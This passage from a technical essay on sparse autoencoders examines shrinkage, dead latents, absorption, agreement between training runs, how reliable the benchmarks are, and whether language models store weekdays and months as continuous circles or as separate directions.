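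In the earlier example, the L1 penalty pulled a latent down from its true value of 2 to 1.8. If the penalty is instead a fixed 0.4 for each active latent, the loss when this latent is active is $(2 - z)^2 + 0.4$, which is lowest at $z = 2$. Switching the latent off would give a loss of 4, so it stays on. JumpReLU penalizes the count of active latents in this way and trains its thresholds with an approximate gradient for the count. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as the L1 design for a comparable reconstruction. TopK also avoids shrinkage because it has no penalty on size.

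Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the number of dead latents in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Up to 90% of the latents in their large autoencoders died without countermeasures, but countermeasures kept the share to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents. The main countermeasure is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual left by the active ones. This gives dead latents the gradient they otherwise lack and moves them towards what the dictionary is missing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) uses a version that counts a latent as dead after more than 20 batches without activating.

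Dead latents are now a minor problem in dictionaries of moderate size. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 0.1% of latents were dead in fully trained autoencoders with at least 73,728 latents. But only 1% were dead in an autoencoder with a random, untrained encoder, so a latent that fires hasn't necessarily learned anything.

### Absorption and its price

In a Matryoshka autoencoder, each nested portion of the dictionary, up to the whole, has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the training loss adds up their errors. A general latent in the smallest portion has to fire even on inputs that a more specific latent covers, because the specific latent may not be in that portion.

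In the earlier spelling example, the feature $f_1$, "starts with S", occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with $f_2$, "is the word *short*", on another 20%. Suppose the smallest portion contains only the latent for $f_1$. If absorption stops that latent from firing on "short", the portion reconstructs nothing there, and the squared error of 2 adds 0.4 to the average. If the latent does fire on "short", the portion misses only $f_2$, and the average error is 0.2. Absorption therefore raises this error by 0.2 while reducing the penalty by $0.2\lambda$, so for any $\lambda$ below 1 it no longer lowers the total loss.

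However, $f_1$ is not the best atom for the small portion. Of the inputs that contain $f_1$, 40% also contain $f_2$, so hedging, by using the atom $f_1 + 0.4 f_2$, lowers the average error from 0.2 to 0.12. The full dictionary has a separate latent for $f_2$, so its error is lowest when the general latent's atom is $f_1$ alone. If the two errors count equally and the general latent always fires with value 1, the best compromise is $f_1 + 0.25 f_2$. The general latent now fires where it should, but its atom contains some of $f_2$, the more specific feature.

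*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2025) reported that the Matryoshka design cut the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained about two percentage points less of the variance. Each atom is still a single direction, so most of the absorption in that comparison came from the training objective. Results on artificial data are less clear because the design's rankings on SynthSAEBench conflict.

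Splitting and hedging have no comparable fix, since both depend on the width of the dictionary and on L0, whose right values are unknown.

### Latents that do not affect the output

An ordinary autoencoder uses latents to represent any direction with enough variance, even one that doesn't affect later layers. End-to-end training, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the rest of the model and penalises changes in the next-token prediction. The autoencoder therefore isn't penalised for leaving out a direction that doesn't affect the prediction. On GPT-2 small, ordinary autoencoders needed more than twice as many active latents per token as end-to-end ones to preserve the same share of the model's performance.

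The weakness of this approach is that quite different activations can lead to the same output, so a reconstruction can score well even if the later layers process it differently from the original activation. Braun and colleagues therefore also tried a version that has to match the original activations in later layers.

### How much two runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders, each with about 32,000 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They paired the two autoencoders' latents one to one, first by encoder direction and then separately by atom. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and its similarity to that partner passed the usual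 threshold of 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared. Across nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automatic test. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to fragments of longer words. A single run can therefore miss directions that a person would find meaningful.

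Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them fire at once, and rose when they trained for longer. The effect of adding latents helps explain why their figure for Llama 3 8B, from dictionaries of 131,000 latents, is so far below what Leask and colleagues found for much smaller dictionaries. The design also matters, since autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones.

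Gerasimov and colleagues measured agreement for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent of one run had a close match in the others. They also trained other designs on the same layer. The table compares designs with a similar L0.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% of other runs |
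|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several sparsity levels at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The oldest design, which suffers from shrinkage, is the most consistent but has the worst reconstruction. A plausible reason for its consistency is that the L1 penalty breaks ties that TopK leaves open, as Delisle and Tan's magnitude penalty did. The ranking isn't settled, though. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard design, and that different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the conflict.

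More training helps only up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of TopK latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%. These latents matter less than the stable ones. They fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing a set of them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents.

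An experiment can overstate how well dictionaries from different runs agree if the runs share a starting point. Archetypal autoencoders, a 2025 design by Fel and colleagues, build every atom as a weighted average of representative data points, and their dictionaries appeared very stable. But every run started from the same data points, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs random starts instead, the average distance between dictionaries (one minus the cosine similarity of the nearest atoms) ended at about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed, which probably makes latents from neighbouring layers look more alike.

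Two latents can also have nearly the same atom and still fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore removed a latent from an image model, separately removed its match, which came from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the width of the dictionary. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches. The test is strict, because even two latents with identical atoms and equal overall strength fail a version of it at the edited layer if the cosine similarity between their activation patterns is below 0.875. Li also trained on only 4,000 images, which may have lowered the pass rates.

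### One dictionary badly found, or many equally good ones?

Runs could disagree because the training or the objective fails to pick out the network's one correct list of directions. They could also disagree because some features have several dimensions and no correct axes, so no run's choice is better than another's. Only the second explanation conflicts with the assumption that features are one-dimensional.

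Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable atoms of one run rarely match those of another but span a similar subspace, which seems to favour the second explanation. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms account for another run's unstable atoms almost as well as the other run's own main directions do. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts the same pattern for sparse autoencoders by analogy with linear autoencoders, which have no sparsity. In linear autoencoders, all the best solutions for a given sample share one subspace, and the training procedure determines which coordinates describe it.

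But the shared subspace is large. The unstable atoms had an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of the space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the unstable atoms had an effective dimension of more than 450, compared with two for a plane that might hold the days of the week.

Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the pattern in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The assumption held by construction, because every feature was one-dimensional and each input was the sum of a few features. TopK autoencoders found the 80 generic features in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers later recovered some of the true directions by clustering the inputs on which only one unstable latent fired,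 so the data contained information that training had failed to use. Unstable latents in a stable subspace are therefore compatible with both explanations, and Gerasimov and colleagues say that they haven't shown where every unstable latent in a real model comes from.

A simple circle is also an unlikely cause of disagreement at the usual threshold. If four atoms are spaced evenly around a circle, every direction in its plane is within 45 degrees of an atom, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.71. Two runs could therefore divide the same circle in different places and still count as agreeing. Atoms would go unmatched only if the runs placed very few on the circle, spaced them badly, or mixed in directions from outside the plane. Something like this presumably happened in the artificial data. Objects with more dimensions could cause disagreement more easily, because the number of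 atoms needed to cover them this closely grows quickly with the dimension.

Another experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that some of the disagreement between runs is avoidable. They pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as a normal autoencoder. A reproducible dictionary can therefore achieve about the same TopK loss as one from an ordinary run. Further training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, so those directions may be slightly better for reconstruction.

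In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tried to make individual training runs agree with each other. They call a design nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two runs learn nearly the same atoms and give nearly the same latent values on almost every input, apart from order and sign. Agreement on atoms alone isn't enough, because they prove that for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents. The four-atom dictionary from earlier has this ambiguity, since $1.2a_1 + 1.6a_2$ equals $2a_4$.

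Nelson and colleagues make three changes to TopK. First, they let latents take negative values, so one latent can replace two with opposite atoms. Second, they add a loss term that keeps atoms that might fire together nearly at right angles. Third, they replace the single-pass encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. They also prove that two runs must nearly agree if the reconstruction error is small enough, atoms that fire together overlap little, and the combinations of active atoms are varied enough.

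The changes worked almost perfectly on artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. With all three changes, the average cosine similarity between matched atoms rose from 0.61 for TopK to 0.999, and the overlap between the sets of latents active on the same input rose from 11% to 99.7%. TopK was at a disadvantage on this data because the true coefficients could be negative and its latents could not. Allowing negative values alone raised the similarity of the atoms to 0.935.

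The same changes gave mixed results on Pythia 160M, where similarity between runs was 0.81 for TopK, 0.87 with negative values allowed and 0.80 with all three changes. On both Pythia and DINOv2, an image model, the full version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs tested but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation. They may be right, but if the model has multidimensional features, a better encoder could also reconstruct them more accurately without making runs agree. The theorem can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it guarantees close agreement only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and the full version still missed about 15% of the squared length of the Pythia activations.

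### Can the scores show an improvement?

Claims that one design beats another depend on indirect scores, since nobody has a list of a language model's true features. One such score, explained variance, is a poor guide to how many features an autoencoder has recovered. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at once. Each autoencoder had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch instead of each input, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

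When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The features were independent, so neither hierarchy nor correlation could have caused the failure.

*Sanity Checks* then compares trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stay random. One version fixes the atoms at random directions. Another lets each atom move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at least 0.8. A third fixes the encoder's directions at random and learns only the thresholds and the atoms. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the best latent for a concept (chance is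 0.5). "Editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept near a random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

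Automatic descriptions gave a similar result, with an average score of 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose atoms stayed near their random starting values. *Sanity Checks* concludes that good scores don't prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

That conclusion holds, but these versions still involve some learning. When the atoms are fixed, the encoder still learns, and it determines when latents fire, which affects the scores for probing and descriptions. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start, which is enough to carry much of the feature. The random encoder is the cleanest baseline for probing, and it scored 0.638, against 0.721 for the trained encoder. Across all the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons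 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Learning does affect the scores, but the range between a random encoder and a trained one is small, and any improvement from a new design has to show up within it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined whether the scores in SAEBench, the standard test suite, are precise enough for that. Chanin repeated each test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with the ground truth in artificial data from SynthSAEBench.

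Two of the scores failed badly. Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents for the unwanted property. On artificial data, this score ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers still work. At its usual setting, this score had essentially no correlation with how well the atoms matched the true features. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

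Probing did better, especially a version with 113 datasets in place of the original five. But probing scores can saturate too early. On artificial data, classifiers that used 16 latents had an accuracy above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, although the average similarity between true and learned directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different design scored best with each of the three training seeds.

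These limits also apply to the identifiable autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues report that their four designs score between 0.906 and 0.909 on probing and between 0.031 and 0.044 on targeted probe perturbation. On Chanin's test autoencoder, a reliable difference had to be at least about 0.012 for probing with five latents and 0.083 for targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents removed. The settings may not match exactly, but the differences between the four designs are too small to tell which is better.

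Chanin left the absorption score out of his tests because it measures one particular failure rather than general quality. The Matryoshka design lowers that score from 0.49 to 0.05. This drop is too large to dismiss as the kind of noise he found in other scores, but nobody seems to have tested the absorption score in the same way.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If autoencoders recover a model's features, their latents should be useful for practical tasks. Three studies in 2025 found that simpler methods usually worked better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on latents with logistic regression on the activations. According to Chanin's summary, the latents did worse when data was scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test data differed from the training data. In AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, latents did worse than both prompting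 and a direction computed as the difference between average activations with and without a concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also got disappointing results on a safety-related classification task and announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reply to AxBench, shows how much steering results can depend on factors outside the dictionary, such as how latents are labelled and chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen used public Gemma Scope autoencoders for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. AxBench had relied on descriptions of latents written by a language model, but they labelled latents by comparing when they fired with users' topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each latent. For several of the forums, steering then came close to LoRA, a method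 that trains a small set of additional weights, but it was still worse than prompting. Random latents with their original descriptions performed about as poorly as AxBench had reported.

The improvement did not require training a new dictionary, so much of the poor result in AxBench was due to how latents were chosen and labelled. However, Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts that their latents already matched well, whereas the concepts in AxBench were fixed in advance. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but not that a dictionary contains a good latent for every concept a user might need.

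A classifier on the activations also has an advantage that doesn't depend on how the model represents concepts. The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. With enough labelled examples and a flexible enough classifier, classifying from the activations must therefore work at least as well as classifying from the latents. When the latents give worse results, the encoder has either lost information about the concept or spread it over latents in a way that makes it hard to use.

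There are several reasons why a sparse autoencoder may have no latent that matches a concept as well as a probe does. The concept may be too rare for the dictionary to include, or more specific latents may have absorbed some of the examples on which a general latent should fire. The concept may combine several features, so that no single latent should match it. Or the model may represent the concept as a curve, which the dictionary can only approximate piece by piece. Only the last reason would count against the assumption that features are one-dimensional. Probes also beat latents on SynthSAEBench, even though every feature there was one-dimensional by construction.

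Training the same type of classifier on the activation, the full reconstruction and the residual would narrow down the cause. If the classifier does as well on the reconstruction as on the activation but fails on small sets of latents, the dictionary has kept the information but divided it badly among the latents. If the classifier fails on the reconstruction but succeeds on the residual, the dictionary has left the information out. Even then, the cause could be that the dictionary is too small, that L0 is too low, or that no short list of directions can describe the feature.

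## Are weekdays and months stored as circles or as separate directions?

The days of the week and the months of the year are the best-known candidates for features that no short list of directions can describe. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order, as do those for the twelve months. The open question is whether the model represents the day with one two-dimensional variable, like the hand of a clock, or with a separate direction for each day that happens to lie between its neighbours' directions. Only separate directions would be compatible with one-dimensional features.

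### Finding circles among the atoms

Engels and colleagues looked for multidimensional features without choosing the concepts in advance. They grouped the atoms of ordinary sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, because if a model has a two-dimensional feature, many atoms should lie in or near its plane and have high cosine similarities with one another. They then rebuilt each activation using only the atoms in one group and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most.

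Real activations rarely meet either of their conditions for a reducible feature (independent parts, or parts that are never active together) exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each condition with a score. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b)$$

where the minimum runs over all rotations and $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part gives about the other. It is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent. The mixture index is

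$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

For points in a plane, the mixture index is the largest share of them that fits inside a narrow band around a straight line, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1. If every breed of dog has its own axis, most points have a value of zero on any one axis, so the index is close to 1. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

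In GPT-2 small, one group of atoms gave a circle of weekdays with a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Seven equally common points spaced evenly around a circle would have a mixture index of 2/7, or about 0.29, because a line crosses a circle at most twice. One likely reason the measured index is higher is that the strength of the representation also varies, which makes the shape closer to a cone.

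Other groups gave circles of months and of twentieth-century years, and the open model Mistral 7B also had circles of days and months. Engels and colleagues picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye. When they ranked all 1,000 groups by a combination of the two scores, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

### Swapping one day for another

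To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", for every starting day or month and every interval up to one full cycle.

| Model | Weekday prompts correct (of 49) | Month prompts correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

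GPT-2 has clean circles for weekdays and months but does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

In the other two models, Engels and colleagues patched the circle at the token that names the day or month. They first fitted a linear map from the activation's top five principal components to a point on a circle, with the days evenly spaced around it. To turn Monday into Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's point in the plane of the circle and replaced everything outside that plane with its average over all prompts. The model should then complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Sunday". They measured each patch's effect as the original answer's logit (the raw score a model gives a possible next token) minus the new answer's logit, so a negative difference means the patch worked.

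In the early layers of both models, patching the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Friday. It usually worked better than replacing only the top five components, presumably because the rest of the activation still carried the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where information about the day moves to the final token.

The plane identified from the atoms also worked, scoring -2.01 on average at layer 8 of Mistral, against -2.58 for the fitted plane. When Engels and colleagues reused both planes at layer 6, the atoms' plane scored -2.32 and the fitted plane failed, with a score of 0.03. So a sparse autoencoder can find a plane that the model uses, even though no single atom corresponds to it.

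These patches show that the plane carries the identity of the day, but not in what form, because seven fixed directions in the plane would give the same result. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to many other positions inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. But seven directions and a rule that picks the nearest one would also divide the plane into seven sectors. The main evidence for a continuous angle was a plot of Mistral's activations, in which "very early" on a given day moved the activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

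### Circles from the statistics of text

Since GPT-2 can't do calendar arithmetic, its circles need another explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive them from how often words occur near each other, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a single vector and learn only from these co-occurrences. The learned vectors come from a table of how much more often two words appear together than expected by chance. To a good approximation, each coordinate, taken across all words, is one of the table's leading eigenvectors, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

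Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same entry as June and August. Each row of the months' part of the table is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a table are always sine and cosine waves. Four seasons make a small example. Give each season an entry of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

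$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1.8, 1, 1 and 0.2. The first component is the same for all four seasons, so subtracting the average removes it. The two components with eigenvalue 1 place spring, summer, autumn and winter at $(0.71, 0)$, $(0, 0.71)$, $(-0.71, 0)$ and $(0, -0.71)$, which lie on a circle in calendar order. The last component is smaller, at $0.22$ for spring and autumn and $-0.22$ for summer and winter.

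With twelve months there are waves with one cycle a year, two cycles a year and so on. The slowest waves are the largest, so a plot of the top two components shows a circle. The faster waves don't vanish, though. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, at a rate set by a constant $\sigma$, and derived an amplitude for the wave with $n$ cycles of

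$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}}$$

Under this formula, $a_2$ is always more than half of $a_1$, so the months occupy more than the two dimensions in which people usually plot them.

The predicted shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. The match may be looser for days of the week, since the LessWrong post *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* reports that the days are unevenly spaced, with the weekend apart from the middle of the week.

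The month circle also remains without the statistics that seem to produce it. Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry for a pair of months from a table of 25,000 words, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) Words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" also vary with the season, so the months can get their order from how often they appear with those words. Adding back a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, while adding number words was not. The circle therefore reflects a continuous variable in the text, but a model trained on that text doesn't necessarily represent the values between the months.

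In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) obtained the same circle from a network whose features are one-dimensional by construction. They represented each block of about 20 lines of Wikipedia as a list of zeros and ones marking which of 10,000 common words appeared in it, then trained an autoencoder to compress the list into 1,000 numbers and recover it. Each word is a single feature with its own direction, yet the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order.

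The reason is an effect that Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. In the earlier example of two features stored as $h = f_1 - f_2$, both read as zero when both are present, for a squared error of 2. Suppose now that $f_1$ is "December" and $f_2$ is "Christmas", which often appear together. The network could give them the same direction instead:

$$h = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{f}_1 = \hat{f}_2 = \frac{h}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{2}$$

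When both words are present, the readout for each is exactly 1, and half of that comes from the other word. When only one is present, both readouts are 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.5.

If both words appear in 8% of texts and just one of them in 4%, opposite directions give an average error of 0.16 and a shared direction gives 0.02. For two independent words that each appear in 1% of texts, opposite directions give the smaller error, 0.0002 compared with about 0.01 for a shared direction. The better arrangement therefore depends on how the features correlate.

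The same principle applies to twelve months arranged in a circle. Each month overlaps with its neighbours and with words associated with its season, and points away from the months on the other side of the year. "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas", but if a text mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. Overlap between related words can help a lot. The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct words connected with the Beatles when they were the only input, but it explained more than half of their variance in real texts, where related words accompany them.

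The circle also depends on a shortage of dimensions. Given twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, stored them in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and gave each its own axis when it had twelve. Penalising large weights, as is usual when training language models, favours having features share dimensions because this needs less total weight.

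However, Prieto and colleagues describe circles that correlations can't explain. A network trained only to add numbers on a clock face sees each pair of numbers once, so no two numbers are correlated. It still forms a circle, because it represents the sine and cosine of an angle and computes with them. Keeping only those values preserved 94% accuracy, while removing them left 3%. The shape of a circle in a language model therefore can't show whether it comes from correlations or from this kind of computation. The autoencoder is also only loosely comparable to a language model. Its input covers many lines at once and can include several months, whereas a language model's activation at "Monday" belongs to one token and the context before it.

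### Does the arrangement fall outside superposition?

Jake Mendel, then at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in his 2024 essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that the order of the days is a problem for superposition itself. He imagined a perfect sparse autoencoder whose latents all have accurate descriptions in words. Someone given only these descriptions could try to rebuild the activation space by assigning each feature a random direction, nearly at right angles to the others. In the copy, the same features would be active on the same inputs, but Monday would no longer lie next to Tuesday. If the model uses that closeness, the list of features omits something important. Mendel suspected that such structure is everywhere and that the circles were the easiest case to see.

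This is a good objection to the view that overlaps between features are only noise caused by a lack of space. But Mendel allowed, in passing, that one might also specify the correlations between features. A later review of the essay objected that this concedes the entire argument, because a full set of correlations almost determines the directions. The results on months support the reviewer. Karkada and colleagues predict the circle from co-occurrences alone, and Prieto and colleagues produce it by compressing one-dimensional features.

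So the circle is evidence against the assumption that one-dimensional features have directions as close to perpendicular as the space permits, but not against one-dimensional features themselves. A sparse sum of directions doesn't require that assumption. Part of Mendel's point also stands, because reading a dictionary as a list of separately labelled atoms leaves out the order of the days, even when the angles between the atoms preserve it.

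### A continuous ring or seven spokes?

If the weekday circle were a continuous variable, points between two days would be expected to mean something. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) seemed to find that they do. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations at layer 28 of 32 over the questions with the same correct answer. They then separately drew smooth closed curves through these seven averages and through the model's average output probabilities.

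Distances along the two curves agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. The correlations were lower for straight-line distances between activations, at 0.89 and 0.53. These correlations use only the averages for actual days and months, so they can't show what lies between those averages.

Following the curve is clearly better than taking a straight path for steering late in the model. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability passed smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they took a straight path across the middle of the circle, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. The outputs along the curve also stayed closer to those the model produces without steering, with an average distance of 0.34 for weekdays, compared with 0.93 for straight paths.

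Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, built the weekday ring in the same way but steered much earlier, at layer 2. They moved the activation of the weekday token around the ring in neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effects at the end of the sentence. Llama's response changed little near each of the seven days and quickly on the arcs between them.

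Earlier work found that small changes to an activation tend to have little effect near naturally occurring activations and more effect elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues therefore mapped how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28, at points on, inside and outside the ring. The map had seven minima, one at each day, each extending outwards from the centre as a spoke.

This contrast was larger for changes along the ring than for changes in all directions taken together. Along the ring, sensitivity between days was 3.7 times that at the days in Llama 3.1 8B, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. For all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The steps might have arisen because the weekday names are separate tokens. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those tokens from the output, the pattern weakened but kept its seven peaks. They acknowledge that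 nobody fully understands why these low-sensitivity regions form or how reliably they mark natural activations.

Their other tests don't depend on sensitivity. They first revisited the time-of-day shifts that Engels and colleagues had observed, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. If the angle measured time, midnight should lie about halfway between two days, roughly 26 degrees from each. Earlier hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and later hours towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

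Gupta and colleagues then used steering to test whether the small shift within the plane affects the hour the model predicts. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took the difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part along the ring, and steered the same distance along what remained. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore represents the time of day in a direction separate from the ring.

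The space between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tried sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the pair of days and the degree of confidence. As the two days became closer to equally likely, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, ending 21 to 27% closer to the centre, and did not drift towards the other day. When the other day became more likely, most activations switched to that day's spoke. A set of one-dimensional features would behave this way, with the direction giving the day and the length giving the confidence. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart, because the spokes of adjacent days are too close together to separate cleanly.

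Finally, Gupta and colleagues searched ordinary web text for activations between the days, using 32,799 excerpts that ended in a weekday. The activations for a single day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the arcs between days looked well filled. They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. The original spread had come mostly from context shifting all seven days together, rather than moving individual days around the ring.

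This last test might miss some cases because English often gives the time after the day, as in "Monday evening", and an activation at "Monday" can't reflect a later word. But the result was the same for the sentences with explicit hours, which put the time first.

The difference in layer explains why the steering experiments disagree. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at the position where Llama gives its answer, only a few layers before the output. Those last layers do little except turn the activation into logits, and a gradual change in logits produces a gradual change in probabilities. For example, if the logits for Tuesday and Wednesday move steadily from 4 and 0 to 0 and 4, the probability shifts smoothly from Tuesday to Wednesday, regardless of how earlier layers represented the days.

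Steering at layer 2 leaves most of the network to process the change. Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. The response was stepped when they steered the weekday token at layer 2 and smooth when they steered the answer position at layer 28. The smooth path is useful for controlling outputs, but it is not good evidence that the model represents a continuous week.

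### A circle the model does not rotate

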